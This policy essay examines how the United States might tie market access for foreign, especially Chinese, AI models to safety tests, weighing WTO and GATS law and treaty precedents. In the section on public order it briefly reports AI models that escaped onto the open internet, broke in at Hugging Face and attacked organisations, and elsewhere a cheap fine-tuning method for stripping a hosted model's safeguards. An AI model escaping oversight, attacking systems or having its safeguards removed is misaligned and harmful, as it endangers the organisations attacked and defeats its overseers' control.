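CoCom operated alongside the treaties but was not part of any bargain. The United States also tried making trade conditional. In October 1972 the Nixon administration agreed to give the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation tariffs, and Moscow agreed to repay wartime debts. Congress had to approve the tariffs, and Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying them, along with government credits, to communist countries that restricted emigration. They were mainly concerned about the emigration of Soviet Jews.

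The threat of the Jackson-Vanik amendment seemed to work before it became law. Moscow stopped collecting a heavy tax on educated emigrants in 1973, and about 35,000 Jews left that year, up from about 13,000 in 1971. In October 1974 Senator Jackson announced an understanding that would let at least 60,000 people leave each year. The Soviet government publicly denied making any such promise. Congress passed the amendment anyway and separately capped new export credits at 300 million dollars, which made the reward much smaller. President Ford signed the law on 3 January 1975, and Moscow rejected the trade agreement within two weeks. Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 that year.

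Opponents of linkage often leave out the later figures, which fit their argument less well. Emigration rose to about 51,000 in 1979, fell below 1,000 in 1984 and passed 70,000 in 1989. The law stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain these swings. They follow US-Soviet relations, which were good around SALT II, bad after the invasion of Afghanistan and good again under Gorbachev. Arms control mostly followed the same pattern. The collapse of the trade agreement did not end the talks on strategic weapons, which produced SALT II four years later.

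The Soviet precedent partly applies to AI. The Soviet government made concessions while it could call them its own decision, and refused once an American senator announced them as a victory. Cai's conditions for Chinese cooperation reflect the same sensitivity. She favours exchanging incident reports and testing methods reciprocally, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. A public American law that offered chips in return for Chinese safety tests would closely resemble such a framework.

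The size of the demand also matters. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that economic pressure works when the target depends more on the relationship than the other side does, and when the demand is small enough for the target to accept. It says recent American pressure on China met none of its conditions. For example, several American chip companies earned more in China than at home. Reporting a serious AI accident is a much smaller demand than opening the borders or abandoning open-source models, so by this reasoning China is more likely to agree to it, with or without pressure.

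Linkage also works only if the government will carry out its threat. China received most-favoured-nation tariffs in 1980 under a waiver that the president had to renew every year. In May 1993 President Clinton made the next renewal depend on progress on human rights. American exporters lobbied hard against losing the Chinese market, and a year later he renewed the waiver and dropped the link, although China had not met all the conditions. Chip makers would similarly oppose a threat to withhold chips over a missed incident report, and Beijing has reason to expect Washington to back down again.

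## Can access be tied to safety instead of nationality?

A trade threat like the Jackson-Vanik amendment works only if another government changes its policy, whereas a safety test requires something only of the company that supplies the model. If the United States admitted every AI model that passed a test, Moonshot could sell its passing models to Americans on the same terms as OpenAI, without either government conceding anything first.

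### A test for every model

In July 2026, MacCarthy proposed tying access to safety instead of nationality. A neutral technical body would write standards for three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and models that escape human control. Authorised auditors would test each model against the standards and certify those that pass. The fuller version in Just Security, written after Moonshot released Kimi K3, adds testing after a model's release, so that regulators could take it off the market if they found a flaw the earlier tests had missed.

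Proposals differ on who should run the tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would have a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, oversee a network of vetted auditors. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety objectives, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). Anthropic wants special measures against Chinese companies that copy American models, but it also supports testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

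MacCarthy's July proposal would apply the tests to every model, but it describes the duty on cloud companies and model-sharing websites as checking foreign open models. If Hugging Face had to demand a certificate for Kimi K3 but not for an open model from Nvidia, the rule would discriminate by origin and cause legal trouble, whatever the test measured. To avoid this, the duty would have to cover American open models too.

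### Would a test break any trade duty?

An identical test for every supplier does not discriminate on its face. China could complain under the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule or national treatment only if the test put Chinese models at a disadvantage in practice.

It is less certain that safety conditions would comply with the market access rule. The closest existing law is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for high-risk systems and imposes separate duties on the developers of the most capable general models. The Act treats foreign and domestic suppliers alike. Sekine (2024) nevertheless thinks it may breach the market access rule, because it keeps some services off the EU market and the EU's schedule lists no such limit. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) also finds a potential conflict in the Act's bans. Fang, in *The Legality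 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act under GATS Rules*, agrees but thinks exceptions could excuse the bans in specific circumstances.

A safety test is easier to defend than a ban. The panel in the American gambling case held that the market access rule covers limits on quantity, that a separate article covers quality requirements, and that no measure falls under both. A safety test that any number of developers can pass does not cap the number of chatbots, just as a driving test does not cap the number of drivers. The comparison would fail if the standard were so strict that no foreign model could meet it.

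### The general exceptions, step by step

If a panel found a breach, the United States could invoke the general exceptions in GATS Article XIV. It would have to show that the test serves one of the listed aims and is necessary for it, and that officials apply the test even-handedly.

#### Aim

The aims include health and public order, and Sekine notes that panels respect each country's judgement about its values. A model that helps make a pathogen threatens health, and one that helps shut down a power grid threatens public order. GATS lets a country invoke public order only against a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Loss of human control would have been hard to prove a few years ago, but the United States could now cite OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's report that its models had got onto the open internet and attacked three organisations.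 Both companies learned what had happened only days or weeks later.

#### Necessity

Sekine calls necessity the biggest hurdle for the EU's law, and it would be the biggest for an American test too. The Appellate Body weighs the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it and the amount of trade it restricts. It then asks whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The United States passed this stage in the gambling case. The panel had faulted it for not negotiating with Antigua first, but the Appellate Body held that talks with an uncertain outcome do not count as an alternative measure. The United States would therefore not have to negotiate with China before adopting a test.

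How much a safety test contributes would depend on the danger it addresses. Rules on hosting protect users far better than they stop criminals, so the United States would have a better case if it described the test as a way to protect users and the systems they run.

China could cite the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models as a less restrictive alternative. Developers of the riskiest models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, and the EU can fine developers that break the rules up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. They do not need a government certificate before release.

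The United States could answer that a fine comes too late for open weights, because nobody can take them back, and that a developer that gives its model away may have little revenue or property within a regulator's reach. This argument is weaker for a hosted model, because the supplier can switch it off. A panel might therefore accept mandatory testing before a developer releases open weights, but ask why incident reports and fines would not be enough for a hosted model.

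#### Even-handed application

The United States lost the gambling case at this last stage. It could not show that its ban applied equally to American companies, because a federal statute appeared to let them take remote bets on horse races. An AI safety test could fail in the same way if officials gave American developers time to fix a flaw but excluded a foreign developer immediately. Anthropic was able to end the June 2026 controls by improving its safeguards, and Moonshot would have to get a similar chance.

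### Domestic regulation and other countries' tests

GATS also has rules on ordinary domestic regulation. In sectors that a country has opened, its technical standards must be based on objective and transparent criteria and be no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. WTO negotiators have defined technical standards as measures that lay down a service's characteristics or how it is supplied, so Sekine classes the EU's requirements for high-risk systems as technical standards. A test for dangerous abilities also fits that definition.

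The words "quality of the service" fit less well. A chatbot that gives excellent hacking advice may be a high-quality service to the hacker, and the people it harms are not its customers. China could argue that the test does nothing to ensure quality. The United States would then have to go back to the general exceptions, which cover harm to others.

These rules also affect who does the testing. In 2021, 67 WTO members, including the United States and China, agreed that authorities that license services should decide independently of the suppliers they license. An industry body like the one Hassabis wants would need safeguards to meet that standard, because American developers would be judging their Chinese competitors.

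If a panel treated model weights as goods, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) would probably apply. It covers compulsory product requirements and the procedures for checking them. It lists national security as a legitimate aim of such requirements and, unlike the security exceptions, does not require an emergency. But the requirements may not discriminate or restrict trade more than necessary, and governments should use international standards where suitable ones exist.

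Developers would find it expensive to pass a separate test in every country, so governments may want to accept one another's results, which GATS Article VII allows. The United States could accept certificates from Britain's AI Security Institute and refuse Chinese ones, but it would have to give China an adequate chance to show that its tests were equally good. Cantore's *How Does it Feel to Be on Your Own?* notes that the article seems to let a country recognise some members' standards and not others', provided it does not abuse this freedom. The limits of the freedom are unsettled, and *MFN and the GATS* suggests that how selective recognition fits with the MFN rule may depend on how Article VII is interpreted. Article VII also refers to certifying suppliers, so a certificate for a single model may not qualify.

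Some trade agreements already allow for testing of AI. A footnote in a 2024 protocol on data flows between the EU and Japan states that either side may require certification of AI products and services before their sale or use. Sekine reads the footnote as confirming a freedom that governments already had. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore goes only slightly further, obliging its parties to try to promote frameworks for safe AI. Neither agreement commits a government to accept another's test results.

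The practical obstacle is that national rules differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments place the duty to evaluate models in different parts of their systems and attach different consequences to the results, or none. A failed evaluation might block a model in Britain but only be recorded elsewhere. Recognizing another country's certificates also depends on confidence that its regulator will act on what it finds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore rates countries on joint investigations and enforcement against foreign suppliers as well as on the recognition of certificates.

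Other industries partly solve this problem through accreditation. National accreditation bodies check the competence of testing laboratories, and international networks of these bodies get members to trust one another's checks. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) see these networks as a base for mutual recognition of AI certificates but say they do not yet cover AI. If they did, an accredited Chinese laboratory could test Kimi K3 to an American standard without Moonshot having to send anything to Washington.

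### Objections to a national test

#### Secret questions

Auditors cannot publish the questions they use to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, because the questions might themselves be dangerous and developers could train models to pass them. Yet a company that fails a secret test cannot tell whether the result was fair. GATS does not require members to disclose confidential information when disclosure would be contrary to the public interest. A government could therefore keep the questions secret but publish the dangers it tests for, the method and the pass mark, and let an independent reviewer with a security clearance hear appeals. China's filing system, which has a public standard for test questions, already works partly this way.

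#### Disguised protection

A government can also choose a test that its own companies will pass. Suppose auditors give each model 100 hacking tasks and fail any model that completes more than 20. An American hosted model and a Chinese open-weight model each complete 5 tasks with their safeguards on. With the safeguards off, the American model completes 70 and the Chinese model completes 50. If auditors leave the safeguards on, both models pass, although anyone who downloads the Chinese model can remove its safeguards. If auditors turn the safeguards off only for downloadable models, the Chinese model fails and the more capable American model passes.

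There is good reason to treat hosted and open-weight models differently, because the public cannot normally remove a hosted model's safeguards. But the rule would fall mainly on Chinese developers, who lead in open-weight models. Indonesia won a similar case in 2012, after the United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. The Appellate Body found that this breached the TBT agreement, because menthol also makes smoking easier to start.

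An American test would also have to treat hosted models consistently. Many companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Auditors who remove the safeguards from Kimi K3 should therefore do the same with any hosted model that customers can fine-tune.

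#### A rival that refuses

China might not let its companies submit models to an American agency. Just Security replies that China already requires foreign developers to submit theirs before serving the Chinese public. This is a fair answer to a complaint about principle, but it wouldn't get the Chinese models tested. The problem is smaller for open-weight models, which American scientists can examine without anyone's permission, as they did with Kimi K3. If the developer of a hosted model refused testing, the model would be excluded because it had not passed, and the United States would have to apply the same rule to American developers.

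A developer could reasonably refuse to hand over its weights, because it would risk losing its most valuable property. American companies would have the same fear about Chinese examiners. Auditors could query a hosted model without receiving its weights, but they would then depend on the developer to give them the same model that customers get.

#### Weights that nobody can recall

Withdrawing a certificate would leave downloaded copies in use. Gomes argues that one country's limits are unlikely to contain open models and, without a supervised alternative, push use into places where nobody can monitor it. Gomes's evidence is suggestive at best. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, but those were company rules about chatbots, not national rules about model weights.

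The most serious objection to tying access to safety concerns published weights. To prevent harm from them, a government has to test the model before release. An American agency's test could not have stopped the release of Kimi K3, because Moonshot was free to publish the weights from Beijing whatever the result. China's government could have required a test and blocked the release. Washington therefore needs an agreement under which foreign regulators run their own tests.

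### Certifying governments

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. Each country would license its own developers, large data centres and most capable models. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them.

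Trade rules would put pressure on countries to become certified. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. A stronger version would require countries to write these restrictions into their own law to keep their certificates. A government that wanted to spare a friendly but uncertified country would then risk its own access to the other members' markets. Enforcement agreements usually fail because each country leaves the unpleasant work to others, and this condition would make enforcement the default. However, the arrangement would be fragile because the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

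The model comes from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise air safety. It does not ground airlines, but the United States can bar those from a country that falls short of the organization's standards. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations against money laundering rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. They acknowledge that the task force's effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

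National regulators would do the testing, so a developer's secrets would stay in its own country. But the central body would need some technical knowledge to write good standards, and rival governments might use the body to spy. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets only a few staff see sensitive information and holds private briefings with its director general. They also accept that the United States and China have less in common on AI than nuclear powers have on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. A club of friendly countries could start sooner and share more, but it would have less legitimacy with everyone outside it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) leaves open how to persuade countries to take part.

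Certifying countries also brings nationality back, because a careful company in an uncertified country could not sell to members, however safe its model. The United States once had a similar rule, which banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the ban, partly because it excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe equipment and because the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes, allowed in shrimp caught with the right equipment, and offered talks to the countries it had neglected. The Appellate Body upheld the revised rule in 2001.

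An AI scheme modelled on the revised shrimp rule would let a company from an uncertified country apply to be tested individually. Trager and colleagues think trade limits based on agreed international standards would probably count as necessary if they reduced the danger. This is reasonable for a ban on hosting dangerous models, but less convincing for a ban on every product whose supply chain includes uncertified AI, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used Qwen to design a washing machine.

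### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

Several environmental treaties limit trade with countries outside them. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, lists the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the convention on endangered species and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the most useful precedent because it regulated an industry.

The Montreal Protocol required its parties to reduce their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and aerosols that damage the ozone layer, and to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties. Within three years of the treaty's entry into force, the parties also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Parties that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties. Brack notes that a non-party was exempt if the parties determined,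 from data it submitted, that it was meeting the treaty's limits, so a country's conduct mattered more than its membership.

The treaty also provided for possible limits on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. The parties decided in 1993 that such limits were not feasible. That decision counts against the widest import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues, because AI usually leaves no more trace in a finished product than a cleaning fluid does.

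Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew from 46 countries to every country in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The early members included all the major producers, so a country that stayed out lost access to the most important suppliers and markets. Countries also had other reasons to join. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined within two years. Chemical companies had also developed alternatives to CFCs. We therefore can't know how many countries would have joined without the threat to their trade.

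Brack also found that negotiators later disagreed about whether the limits were meant mainly to increase membership or to stop companies from moving factories to countries without controls. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that freer trade was associated with faster ratification of the treaty's later amendments. That result supports using trade as a reward, but it does not test the import bans.

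The early members of a safety treaty matter because their share of the market affects whether other countries gain by joining. In an invented example, Ruritania's AI companies earn 10 billion dollars a year abroad, and meeting the treaty's safety standards would cost the country 3 billion a year. If members account for a share *s* of the foreign earnings, staying out costs Ruritania 10*s* billion a year, so it gains by joining only if *s* is above 30 percent. A treaty whose members have 20 percent of the market would lose them Ruritania's trade without persuading it to join, but one whose members have 50 percent would probably keep its trade and persuade it to join.

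China's foreign earnings from AI are modest, so members might have to offer it chips as well. If members offered Ruritania chips that were worth 4 billion dollars a year to it, Ruritania would gain from joining even if they bought none of its AI. Offering chips to China would work only if Beijing still wanted American ones.

### The waiver for conflict diamonds

Nobody has challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade limits at the WTO, so its parties have never had to prove that an exception covers those limits. Governments took less legal risk when they acted to keep rebel armies from financing wars with diamonds. Under the Kimberley Process, which began in January 2003, participants certify each shipment of rough diamonds as free of links to rebel financing, and they trade rough diamonds only with one another. These rules discriminate against non-participants and restrict imports and exports.

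In May 2003 the WTO's members granted a waiver, backdated to January, that excused the participants from the MFN clause for goods, the ban on import and export restrictions, and the duty to apply such restrictions equally to all members. The waiver did not state whether the scheme would have been unlawful without it, so governments that believed the general exceptions already covered the scheme could accept the waiver without abandoning that view. WTO rules require an end date and a yearly review for waivers that last longer than a year, and members have extended this one several times.

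A waiver for an AI treaty could work in the same way. It would excuse trade limits against countries that did not require safety tests, and for hosted models it would have to cover the duties in GATS. Its end date would suit a technology whose dangers change quickly. But members in practice grant waivers only by consensus, so China or the United States could block a waiver aimed at itself. The procedure can protect a treaty backed by the main powers against complaints by other members, but it cannot force a main power to join.

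The Kimberley Process also had an easier task, because officials can seal diamonds in a box with a numbered certificate. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them perfectly and send them abroad without passing through customs, so an AI certificate would have to apply to the companies that host the model.

### What a Security Council decision would add

The United Nations Security Council can order every state to act against something it decides is a threat to international peace. The security exceptions in GATT and GATS cover measures a country takes to carry out such orders, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties when they conflict. If the Council ordered all states to block models that had failed an agreed test of whether they help with biological weapons, a government that obeyed would not have to show that an emergency existed or that relations with the supplier's country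 had broken down.

In 2004 the UN Security Council set a precedent for a general rule of this type. It required every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, and it did not name a target country.

The wording of a resolution would matter because a panel could check whether the Council had required the measure. A resolution that only encouraged states to test AI might not be enough. Sekine suggests that the clause could cover the EU's AI Act if the law's purpose matched Charter obligations, but that seems doubtful while no Council decision requires anyone to regulate AI.

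The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council resolution. Trager and colleagues consider referrals to the Council too political and too slow for policing individual violations. A resolution would therefore be more useful for extending an agreement between the main powers to the rest of the world than for creating one.

### Three rules compared

The table assumes an American rule on Chinese models. The entries on cooperation are judgements, since no government has yet tried all three rules.

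| Rule | Legal ground | Weakest point | Enforceability | Likely effect on China's willingness to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by nationality | Security exception, if the facts fit one of its listed situations | The two governments still cooperate, so an emergency is hard to prove, and the ban covers harmless models | Good for hosted services; poor for downloaded weights and models that others have adapted | Negative, because it supports the suspicion that safety is a pretext |
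| Ban until China opens its market | None in WTO law without permission to retaliate, except in government purchasing | The offer to lift the ban reveals a commercial aim | The same as for a ban by nationality, and officials must also decide when China's market counts as open | Probably the most negative, because China would have to loosen its control of political speech |
| Access on passing a safety test | Possibly no breach; otherwise the general exceptions | A test or pass mark that favours American models | Good for hosted services and large hosting companies; no recall of published weights | Neutral, or positive if China helps to write the tests or the United States recognises Chinese ones; negative if the test looks rigged |
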